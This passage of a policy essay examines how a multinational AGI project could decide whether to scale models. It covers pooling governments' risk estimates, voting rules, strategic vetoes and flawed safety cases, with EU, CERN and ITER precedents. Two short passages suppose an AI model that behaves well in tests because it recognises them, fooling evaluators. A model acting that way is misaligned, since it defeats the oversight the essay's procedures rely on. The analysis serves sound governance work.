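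In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A treaty could give a safety board permanent authority and a larger budget, but it couldn't quickly create more experts. Recruiting from nine countries would help a little.

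### Refusing when nobody can make a case

Unreliable estimates might not matter if the board refused every step whose safety it couldn't establish. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that outside auditors would be this strict if companies had to convince them before deploying a model. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements". They would also face strong pressure to let development continue. Westover therefore expects companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

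Westover also objects that a check before deployment may come too late, like braking at the edge of a cliff. Someone could also steal a company's methods before it had deployed anything. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint before pre-training partly answers this if the board considers theft as well as the model's behaviour. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simpler restrictions, such as a six-month delay before anyone uses a new model for AI research. An international project could adopt such a delay without agreeing on any risk estimate, although members who feared a rival would probably still object.

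Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that convincing safety cases may not be possible in time, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. The researchers must show that the next step is safe, and if they can't, the project waits. This rule is a good reply to the argument about ignorance, because a board doesn't need a precise estimate to recognise that nobody has made a convincing case. It doesn't answer the argument about pressure. Repeated refusals would also be risky, because Westover warns that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

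Anthropic's record suggests that promises to stop are hard to keep. An early version of its responsible scaling policy said that complying might require research breakthroughs, which the company took to imply a commitment to pause if the evidence of safety fell behind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But a board with legal authority would be under less pressure to drop such commitments than a company that has competitors and can rewrite its own policy.

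Expert regulators have sometimes withheld approval under pressure. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law at the time approved a drug automatically after 60 days unless the US Food and Drug Administration objected, so Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, had to keep finding the application incomplete. She held out for more than a year while the company pressed for approval, and by then doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

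The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did worse at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001 its staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the owner asked for more time and the Commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the Commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The Commission also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, rather than requiring the owner to show that the plant was safe.

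Davis-Besse shows that legal authority and expert staff aren't enough to keep a regulator from giving in, though two cases can't show how often this happens. An AGI board might find refusal even harder, because the governments it refused would also own the project and appoint the board. The US has faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close private plants, but at nuclear facilities the government runs itself, the expert board can only make recommendations.

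## When governments disagree about the probability

Most of the examples so far gave all nine governments the same risk estimate, so the governments differed only in how much risk they would tolerate. Real governments would also disagree about the probability, so the member that blocks a step might not be the one with the lowest tolerance. Suppose Member 1 tolerates a 0.1% risk and estimates the risk of a training run at 0.05%, while Member 9 tolerates 10% and estimates it at 12%. Member 1 would approve the run and Member 9 would refuse.

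The project could count these votes, or it could merge the estimates into one number and compare that with an agreed limit. The two procedures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose all nine governments tolerate a 1% risk, and five of them put the risk at 0.5% while four put it at 10%. The step passes by five votes to four, but the average estimate is 4.7%, which is over the limit. A yes-or-no vote records only which side of the limit each estimate is on, so the result would be the same however far above 1% the four higher estimates were.

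### Two ways to average

The simplest way to merge estimates is linear pooling, which averages them. Geometric pooling multiplies them and takes the root that matches their number, such as the ninth root for nine estimates. These are by far the most studied methods, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, the linear average is 5.05%. The geometric average is √(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%. The geometric average of their chances of avoiding catastrophe is 94.8%, so the two geometric averages don't add up to 100%. As *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains, geometric pooling therefore needs a final rescaling, which here raises the risk to 1.04%. A project with a 2% limit would go ahead if it used the geometric figure and wait if it used the linear one. With a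 1% limit, the rescaling could change the decision, because it moves the geometric figure above the limit.

The formula also determines how much one worried expert affects the result. If eight experts put the risk at 0.1% and a ninth puts it at 10%, the linear average is 1.2% and the geometric average is 0.17%. Only the geometric average is below 1%, the nine-member project's limit under majority rule.

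Geometric pooling gives substantial weight to experts' very low probability estimates, and it typically performs better than linear pooling on real data, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). But such comparisons require events whose outcomes are known, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test a method against.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) matches formulas to situations. For example, geometric pooling is exactly right when two experts have separate evidence and both overstate it in a particular way, reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence justifies 4 to 1. In other situations neither average is right. Suppose both experts started at 10%, and one then found strong evidence of safety and moved to 0.1%, while the other learned nothing new. The best estimate is 0.1%. If instead both started at 0.1%, and one found a serious danger and moved to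 10%, the best estimate is 10%. It therefore helps to ask how the experts reached their numbers before averaging them.

Governments might also misreport their estimates. Under geometric pooling, a single estimate of exactly 0% or 100% determines the result. If a government that wanted to go ahead reported a risk of one in a trillion and another reported 10%, the merged figure would be about one in three million, while the linear average would be 5%. Linear pooling therefore protects better against false reassurance, though a government that wanted to block a step could report 100% and push the average of two estimates to at least 50%. The project could limit both tactics by setting a minimum and maximum estimate.

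### Merging beliefs and values separately

If experts estimate the risk and governments choose the limit, the project combines beliefs in one procedure and values in another. It can then reach a decision that everyone involved opposes, even though separating the two seems sensible.

Suppose Member 1 puts the risk of a step at 0.05% and Member 9 puts it at 8%. Each estimate is below that member's own tolerance, so both approve. If the project averages their beliefs and values separately, the linear average of the estimates is about 4%. On the scale used earlier, their average loss from catastrophe is 5,400 and their average value of waiting is 45, which gives a tolerance of 55/5,500, or 1%. The project then refuses a step that both members want, because it has combined Member 9's high estimate with Member 1's large loss.

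Geometric pooling avoids that result but can produce a worse one. Suppose Member 5 puts the risk at 1.1% and Member 9 at 10.2%, and each finds its own estimate too high to accept. Averaging their values gives a tolerance of 5.5%, and the geometric average of their estimates is only 3.4%, so the project goes ahead although both members refuse.

A cleverer formula wouldn't solve the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that meet these conditions:

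- the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values;
- if all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the group never chooses one option when every member prefers another, a requirement that economists call the Pareto principle.

They proved that any such procedure must be dictatorial about beliefs, so an AGI project would always use one government's risk estimate and ignore the other eight. To avoid this, the founders would have to drop one of the conditions.

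### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues against the Pareto principle. In his example, an outside funder could build a bridge between a poor country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country favour the bridge because they want their traditional way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life, and favour the bridge because they expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious and thinks it gives the funder no reason to build the bridge, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

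Something similar could happen with a scaling decision. Suppose governments A and B don't know whether the next model will be able to automate AI research. A thinks it probably will, and wants the faster progress this would bring. B thinks it probably won't, and dreads that outcome, but would welcome an ordinary improvement. Waiting is worth zero to both.

| | Value if the model automates research | Value if it is an ordinary improvement | Estimated chance that it automates research | Expected value of going ahead |
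|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 10 | −10 | 80% | 6 |
| Government B | −30 | 10 | 10% | 6 |
| Average of the two | −10 | 0 | 45% | −4.5 |

Both governments approve the step, with the same expected gain. Yet if the model automates research, B loses more than A gains, and if it doesn't, their gains and losses cancel out, so the two governments together have no net gain in either case. A unanimity rule would still allow the step because it requires only that both approve, whatever their reasons.

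Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond to the impossibility result by weakening the Pareto principle, so that the group must respect a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. In their example, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. At least one of them must be badly mistaken, so society needn't endorse the duel. Under the weaker principle, the group can again merge probabilities and values separately, and each must be a weighted average of the members'.

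A project could therefore keep its risk estimate separate from its limit if it gave up the promise to follow every unanimous vote, but it should do so only for approvals. If every government approves a step but the merged estimate is above the limit, a delay gives them time to find out why. If every government refuses, the project should wait whatever the averages are, since no member thinks the risk is worth taking.

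In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) offer a test that a project could use before a vote. Under this test, unanimity counts only if everyone would still prefer the same option under a single set of beliefs. In the table, A would approve only if the chance of automated research was above 50%, and B only if it was below 25%. Their agreement fails the test because no shared estimate would satisfy both. Members 1 and 9 in the earlier example pass because both would approve at a shared estimate of 0.05%. Passing means that their approvals are compatible, but 0.05% could still be the wrong estimate.

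### New evidence, and evidence that nobody shares

The project would have to update its estimate as test results arrived, and under linear pooling the answer depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after the update. Suppose the two estimates are 0.1% and 10%, as before, and a test gives a result that both experts consider ten times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Updating each estimate and then averaging gives 27%, while averaging first and then updating gives 35%. Geometric pooling gives 9.5% in either order.

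Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that this is a general problem. A group that updates consistently, and follows its members' shared preferences at least when they hold the same beliefs, must average values linearly and probabilities geometrically. If a group doesn't update consistently, someone might manipulate its decisions by delaying information. Consistency is useful in a project that votes repeatedly, but it doesn't make the estimate right. In this example, the geometric average is by far the lowest figure because the expert who estimated 0.1% pulls it down. If the choice of formula would change a decision, the project would do better to investigate the disagreement than to trust either average.

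Experts who agree on a probability can still all be wrong, because each may hold a different piece of the evidence. Mongin shows this with an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is two and their unanimous answer is wrong.

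Suppose an AI model would cause a catastrophe if, and only if, it has a certain hacking skill and the data centre has a certain security hole, each with a 1% chance. One government's experts discover that the model has the skill, and another's discover that the data centre has the hole. Each team now puts the risk at 1%, because it still thinks the other condition is unlikely. Any average of their estimates is also 1%, but both conditions are met, so a catastrophe is certain if the project goes ahead. The teams would learn this only by telling each other what they had found.

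*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule. The rule can require a group to follow a unanimous preference that every member would abandon if they pooled their private information. Exchanging only the estimates would help a little, because in the hacking example each government would see that the other had become more worried since the tests. But secrecy between members would be dangerous even if every member was honest and competent.

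### How often each rule makes a mistake

When governments disagree about a probability, some estimates fit the evidence better than others, and some voting rules are better at correcting mistakes. A disagreement about values, by contrast, may have no correct answer.

Suppose all nine governments have the same tolerance. Call a system dangerous if going ahead would cause a catastrophe, and safe if it wouldn't. Each government judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe, and votes accordingly. If their mistakes are independent, the rules perform as follows.

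| Votes needed to go ahead | Wrongly approves a dangerous system | Wrongly blocks a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Five of nine | 2% | 2% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 9% |
| All nine | 0.00005% | 87% |

Nine governments deciding by majority make a tenth as many mistakes as one government deciding alone. If approval must be unanimous, they almost never let a dangerous system through, because all nine would have to be wrong at once, but they block most safe ones, because one government's mistake is enough to block a system.

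The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are. With a tolerance of 1%, a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, safe systems are 99 times as common as dangerous ones, so the two error rates matter equally and majority rule does best. If one system in ten is dangerous, requiring six votes instead of a simple majority would roughly halve the expected damage.

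The project's developers might also resubmit a system members had refused. If each vote followed a fresh evaluation, majority rule would have an 18% chance of approving a dangerous system at least once in ten attempts. Under unanimity, the chance over ten attempts would be about 0.0005%, while a safe system would have a 76% chance of approval. Unlimited resubmission therefore weakens majority rule considerably and makes unanimity less obstructive. A project using majority rule should require substantial changes or new evidence before voting again.

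All these figures assume that the governments' errors are independent, which matters as much for governments as for a safety board. If all nine governments rely on one evaluation that is wrong 20% of the time, every rule, even unanimity, wrongly approves a dangerous system 20% of the time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains why majority rule performs well. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For an AGI project, this is an argument for majority rule over leaving the decision to one government. It is also an argument for having more members, as long as each new member judges well and brings its own evidence.

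Voting in secret doesn't make governments' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If one government is wrong about a model, the evidence they shared was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

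Misleading evidence can even make a larger group less likely to be right than a smaller one. Suppose a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and each government has a 40% chance of noticing this. One government deciding alone would be right 40% of the time, but a majority of nine would be right only 27% of the time. The governments might still be right about most models, but the majority would usually be wrong about the deceptive ones, where a mistake could matter most.

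### Strategic voting under unanimity

The table assumes that each government votes according to its own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why voters who all want the right result might not vote this way, using the example of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others must have seen strong evidence, and vote guilty too. If enough jurors think this way, the jury can convict an innocent person whom most of them privately believed innocent.

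A government deciding whether to use its veto could reason the same way. Suppose it starts with a risk estimate of 1%, then raises it to about 4% because its own tests suggest danger. Its veto matters only if the other eight governments approve. If all eight were following their own evidence, their approval would reduce the estimate to less than one in a million, so the government should approve too. But the others may have suppressed their own doubts for the same reason.

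For the nine governments, with a tolerance of 1% and a unanimity rule, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model has an equilibrium in which a government with worrying evidence still votes to approve about 75% of the time. The project then approves 13% of dangerous systems and blocks 37% of safe ones. Under majority rule, both error rates are 2%, and governments with these estimates have no reason to ignore their own evidence. A veto could therefore provide much weaker protection than it appears to.

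*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model by adding the possibility of a mistrial and, separately, limited communication between jurors. In both cases, it finds conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity does better than any other rule. A project whose members could compare evidence and vote again later would be closer to these versions than to the original model.

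*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions matched the theory less closely. Governments may behave differently from jurors or experimental subjects. A minister who suppresses a warning because eight other countries seem confident would struggle to explain it afterwards. Asking each government to publish its estimate and evidence before the vote would make such warnings harder to suppress.

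### The unilateralist's curse

Unanimity can also give too much power to one mistaken member. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a group in which any one member can act for the whole group. Even if all members want what is best for everyone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act, so the group acts too often. In the paper's model, if an action is moderately harmful and each person's estimate contains random error, a group of four is more likely than not to include someone who acts.

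The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the member most pessimistic about it decides. In an AGI project, the resulting error depends on whether the default is to stop or to continue. If going ahead requires unanimity, the nine governments block 87% of safe systems. If stopping requires unanimity, any one government can keep a run going, and the project continues 87% of dangerous runs.

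Nine separate national projects would face the unilateralist's curse. If each could deploy the same dangerous system on its own judgement, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. A joint project with majority rule would reduce this to 2%, if the governments' errors were independent and nobody built the system outside the project. This is a good argument for a joint project even if no government is reckless or selfish.

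Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members could share their evidence, agree to follow a majority vote, or allow for the fact that their own decision matters only when they disagree with everyone else. The last remedy uses the same reasoning that leads Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors to suppress their doubts. In the nine-member example, the two error rates under unanimity, weighted equally, add up to 87 percentage points when governments follow their own evidence and about 50 when they vote strategically in this way. The total under majority rule is only 4, so changing the rule helps much more than getting governments to vote strategically.

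This comparison assumes that the governments share the same values. If one uses its veto because it cares more about future generations, the veto isn't an error, and a majority vote would just overrule it. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. They imagine three agents who can take an action that would affect millions of people. Two of the agents favour it, but almost all of the people affected oppose it. They suggest that it might be better in that case to let everyone affected vote.

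### When the safety argument itself is wrong

A very low risk estimate assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the chance of a mistake in the argument can be far more important than the number it produces. The full risk is:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if it is flawed) × *P*(flawed)

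A report might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the full risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The difference could decide a scaling vote. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 0.01%, low enough for all nine governments. If there is a 10% chance that the safety case is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the full risk is about 1.01%. Member 5 would now vote no, and the step would fail even under majority rule. It would still fail if the calculated risk were zero, because almost all the danger comes from the possible flaw. Present AI safety cases are so weak that 10% may be too low an estimate of the chance that one is flawed.

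Serious safety arguments sometimes fail. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An American particle collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in a central argument of its safety report. The corrected risk estimate was still tiny, but nobody could have known that in advance.

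Long arguments are especially likely to contain mistakes. A safety case with 30 necessary steps, each 99% reliable, would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. That is a reason to distrust a risk estimate of 0.01% that depends on every step, although it doesn't mean the system has a 26% chance of being dangerous, since not every mistake would matter.

One objection is that this reasoning could forbid any action, since no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil, for example, to destroy the world, and that not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Advanced AI is different because there are plausible ways for it to cause a catastrophe. The correction can also lower very high estimates, since an argument that the next system is 99% likely to kill everyone may be flawed too.

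### What independent evaluations could repair

Independent evaluations would reduce several of these problems. A second team repeating the calculations could catch slips, and a team using a different method might notice a danger the first had missed. Ord and colleagues also recommend that a "red" team try to demonstrate the risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. If three evaluations each had a 20% chance of passing a dangerous system, and their errors were independent, all three would pass it only 0.8% of the time.

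The evaluations are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose five of those 20 percentage points came from a blind spot that every team shared, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Three evaluations would then all pass a dangerous system 5.4% of the time, and even a hundred would do so 5% of the time. Getting below 5% would require a method without the blind spot. The project would do better to pay for three evaluations that use different methods than for nine that use the same tests.

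Secrecy could undo this protection if it led the host government to admit only one team, because every vote would then depend on that team's work. A good compromise would be to admit a few teams chosen by different members, let them work separately, and have them share their evidence as well as their estimates. This could uncover a danger like the hacking skill and the security hole, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement like the one between governments A and B, which want different things from the model and might stop agreeing once they knew what it could do.

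## How existing international bodies have decided on shared hazards

Governments with different attitudes to risk have had to decide together before. In the European Union, they vote every year on genetically modified (GM) crops, and they argued for years over the weedkiller glyphosate. Those votes show how a supermajority rule works when members keep disagreeing. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, instead relied on physicists' assurances that the Large Hadron Collider couldn't destroy the Earth. ITER, the fusion project in France, has to satisfy the French nuclear regulator.

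### How the EU approves a GM crop

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU needs approval for the whole bloc. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses the risks to people, animals and the environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in a standing committee. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches one, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the states vote again under the same rule.

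In matters of health and safety, a deadlock in the first committee prevents the European Commission from adopting its draft. After a second deadlock, the Commission may adopt it anyway, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on its committees. For GM crops, *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), also from the Commission, explains that EU law requires it to approve or refuse an application within a reasonable time. Under the rules before 2011, it had to adopt its own proposal if the governments deadlocked.

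One GM soybean recently went through every stage of EU approval. A Chinese company, Beijing DaBeiNong Biotechnology, applied in December 2019 to sell it in the EU as food and animal feed. In July 2025 EFSA concluded that it was as safe as ordinary soybeans. The member states deadlocked in December and again in January 2026. In February the European Parliament passed its 100th resolution against importing a GM crop. The resolution did not legally bind the Commission, which approved the soybean in March. The dates come from the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026).

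### Two decades of deadlock

EU member states never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM crop between the start of the present system, which dates from a 2003 law, and the European Commission's review in April 2015. The Commission's *Annex to the Communication from the Commission* (2015) lists 66 final-stage votes on food and feed and two on cultivation. The states came closest in 2011, when 17 of 27 supported a maize called 1507 but fell four votes short of the 255 needed under the voting weights then in force.

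Sometimes most states opposed approval. In early 2015, 16 of the 28 EU states voted against a GM cotton and ten voted for it, but neither side represented even 40% of the EU's population. The Commission approved the cotton that April.

The Commission was more hesitant about letting farmers grow GM crops in Europe. The developer of maize 1507 applied for approval in 2001, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission was acting unlawfully by failing to move the application forward. In an informal vote in 2014, 19 states opposed growing the crop and five supported it. The opponents held 60% of the weighted votes, short of the roughly 74% needed for a formal rejection. The Commission still hadn't approved the crop for cultivation by the time of its review. Deadlock left the choice to the Commission, which didn't always approve.

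The Commission has continued to decide on GM crops when the states deadlock. In 2024 it adopted ten such decisions, each after the states had deadlocked twice. It approved four more crops in December 2025 after further deadlocks (European Commission, 2025). The states split in April and June 2026 over a maize that tolerates two weedkillers, and the Commission renewed the crop's approval on 29 June.

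GM crops are unusual, though. The EU's health and food committees delivered 1,066 favourable opinions in 2024 and no unfavourable ones, and all ten of their deadlocks were over GM crops. The Commission probably avoids proposing measures it expects to fail, so these figures exaggerate how much governments agree. Still, qualified-majority voting clearly works for most technical decisions. It fails when governments hold firm and opposing views, as they could easily do on scaling decisions.

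### Glyphosate in 2017 and 2023

Glyphosate goes through similar committees. The EU first approved it in 2002. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. In June 2016 the member states deadlocked over renewing the approval, so the Commission extended it until a second EU body, the European Chemicals Agency, had studied the question. In March 2017 that agency also found no grounds for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, according to a European Commission timeline.

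This second opinion didn't produce a majority either. The Commission had said it wouldn't renew the approval without a majority, and it cut the proposed period from ten years to five. The states deadlocked again on 9 November 2017, but on 27 November the appeal committee approved almost the same draft. The European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017) records 18 states in favour, representing 65.71% of the population, nine against and one abstaining.

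Agence Europe reported that Bulgaria, Germany, Poland and Romania had switched from abstaining to voting yes. Three of them had abstained because they wanted the approval to last longer, so governments that found the proposal too cautious had helped cause the earlier deadlock.

Germany had about 16% of the EU's population at the time, so the proposal would have failed without its vote. The German government was divided. DW's *EU license for glyphosate extended by 5 years* (2017) reports that the agriculture minister authorised the yes vote without the agreement of the environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, who reacted furiously. The tolerance formula treats each government as having one view, but this decision for 28 countries depended on which German minister gave the instructions.

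The next assessment ran late. In November 2022 the states deadlocked over a one-year extension, and the Commission granted it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*. In October 2023, 18 of the 27 states voted for a ten-year renewal and three voted against. Six abstained, including France and Germany, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote*, so the supporters represented only 55% of the EU's population. The appeal committee deadlocked in November, with Italy now abstaining too, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). The Commission then renewed the approval until 15 December 2033.

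The deadlock therefore left glyphosate with a ten-year approval, twice as long as the one the states had agreed on in 2017. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023) justifies the ten years by citing two full assessments since 2012, neither of which found a reason to refuse, and adds conditions such as maximum doses. But the Commission also had less need to compromise than in 2017, when it had promised not to act without a majority and so had to offer the states something. In 2023 it could adopt its own draft if they failed to agree.

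### What the experts settled

The governments remained divided despite EFSA's findings. In its 2015 review, the European Commission argued that their objections to GM crops were mostly based on national concerns beyond safety rather than on science. If that is right, the governments disagreed mainly about what to accept, and more testing would have changed few votes.

However, the Commission is a party to this dispute, and its critics also challenge the science. In *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), a resolution the European Parliament passed in July, members complained that EFSA's assessments included no long-term toxicology studies and no detailed analysis of how the crop might interact with pesticide residues. They also noted that a journal had retracted a 2000 paper that many assessments had used to defend glyphosate's safety. Other complaints concerned effects that EFSA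 considers outside its remit, such as economic consequences for farmers.

A technical safety board could face the same difficulty. If a government's real worry were unemployment or American dominance, a convincing safety case about loss of control wouldn't win its vote.

The assessments still mattered a great deal, because after each deadlock the Commission justified its approval by citing a favourable scientific opinion. If EFSA found a crop safe, that was usually enough for its import to be approved, although the governments had never agreed that it should be.

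### Whoever breaks the tie

A fallback clause like this gives a lot of power to whoever breaks the deadlock. If approving and refusing a step each require six votes, the nine-member project deadlocks, as before, on any step with a risk above 0.8% and up to 2%. If the project's director could break the deadlock, the director could in effect choose a limit anywhere in that range.

Abstentions give the director even more power. If Members 5 and 6 always abstain, six of the other seven must agree. They would approve only steps with a risk of up to 0.2% and refuse only those above 5%, so the director would decide everything in between. Governments may like this arrangement because ministers can avoid blame for unpopular decisions by abstaining.

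The Commission didn't want this role, and in 2017 it proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee. On the October 2023 figures, the governments supporting glyphosate would then have represented about 95% of the counted population, and the governments would have approved the renewal themselves. Neither the member states nor the Parliament adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025. The Parliament instead wants crops to need a qualified majority for approval.

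This is a strong argument for settling the fallback before an AGI project's first vote. Once members know whom it favours, those who benefit will resist changing it. The fallback should also be to wait when members deadlock. EU law tends against waiting because it treats an approval requirement as a restriction on trade that needs justification, and it entitles the applicant to an answer. An AGI project need not give developers that right.

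The EU's experience may not transfer well in other respects. Its governments are bound together by courts, a shared budget and thousands of other decisions, so losing a vote on maize is no reason to leave. The Commission can also withdraw an approval if new evidence appears, but withdrawing one after an AI catastrophe would be too late. These votes concern fairly small risks, so they can't show how governments would behave if they thought their survival was at stake, when they might abstain less and threaten to leave more often.

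### Opting out of a shared decision

In March 2015 the EU avoided part of the disagreement with a law that let each member state ban the cultivation of an EU-approved GM crop on its own territory. States could cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, and no longer had to prove a new danger to health or the environment. By that October, 17 states and four regions of other states had used the law to ban GM cultivation. Spain, which grew more than 90% of the EU's GM maize, could continue growing it.

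The opt-out suits cultivation because maize stays where it is planted. Pollen can blow across a border, but a strip of other crops reduces the problem. Animal feed is harder to keep out because it moves freely around the EU's single market. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed a month later, but the Parliament rejected it, partly because members doubted that it could work without border checks. The states have continued to deadlock over imports.

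Glyphosate is an intermediate case. The EU approves the substance, but each state authorises the products that contain it and can restrict them, according to a Commission statement reproduced by the University of Reading. A government outvoted on EU approval can therefore still protect some of its own rivers and parks.

Countries cannot opt out of a risk of global catastrophe as they can with GM crops. Austria can go without GM maize while Spain grows it, and each gets roughly the level of risk it wants. But if one government accepts a 5% chance of human extinction from an AI model, every other country faces the same 5%, including those that banned the model. An AGI project could still offer opt-outs for local harms by letting each member decide whether its hospitals or banks may use a new system. Members would then have fewer disputes to settle by common vote and could reserve it for the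 danger that nobody can opt out of.

### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's case is closer to AGI in that the feared disasters would have affected everyone. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, critics worried that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

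In 2003, a group of mostly outside physicists had examined such scenarios for CERN and found no danger. A second group, four of whose five members worked at CERN, updated the work in 2008. Their main argument was that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years at energies at least as high as the collider's, without destroying them. One objection was that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while some made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and have survived for a very long time.

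CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists that advises the CERN Council, reviewed the second report and endorsed it. The committee presented its conclusions in June 2008 to the Council, where each member state has one vote. Forethought lists CERN among the organisations that decide by majority, but there seems to be no public record of its member states voting on an acceptable probability of disaster. They were assured that there was no danger, and the collider started that September.

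The dispute among CERN's member governments over the Large Hadron Collider was about money. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members supported building it, but Germany and the UK held up approval because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The Council approved the project that December.

People who still feared CERN's collider went to court. A German citizen living in Zurich asked Germany's Constitutional Court to make Germany use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. The court rejected her complaint in 2010, reasoning that she had to explain plausibly how a disaster could happen, however large the disaster she feared. An American lawsuit also failed. Residents of countries outside CERN had no vote in its Council, and the courts gave them no other way to influence the decision.

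The lack of a vote was probably harmless here, because the physicists had good evidence that the risk was negligible. Events like those in the experiment had already happened many times in nature. Even a government with a tolerance of one in a billion could have accepted their conclusion, although whether any argument deserves that much confidence is a separate problem. Training a system more capable than humans has no natural equivalent, so an AGI project's experts would be reporting an uncertain probability, and governments would have to decide what to do about it.

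CERN's way of choosing reviewers would also be a poor model. Most of the second group of reviewers worked for CERN, which wanted to switch the machine on. Outside scientists checked their work, and anyone could challenge the physics because it was public. Similar checks would be harder in an AGI project because much of the evidence would be secret.

### ITER's French regulator

ITER's members must follow French nuclear safety law, so France's nuclear regulator can stop work that all seven of them support. France licensed the plant in 2012, and the regulator, then called ASN, set points at which the project had to stop and wait for its consent. One came before workers welded together the sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel and form the first barrier against a radioactive leak. Once welded, the sections would be very hard to separate.

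In January 2022 ASN refused consent. It wasn't satisfied with the calculations of how much radiation would reach people working around the machine. Extra shielding might solve that, but its weight could be too much for the building's foundations. ASN also wanted evidence that workers could safely weld sections whose edges didn't match the design.

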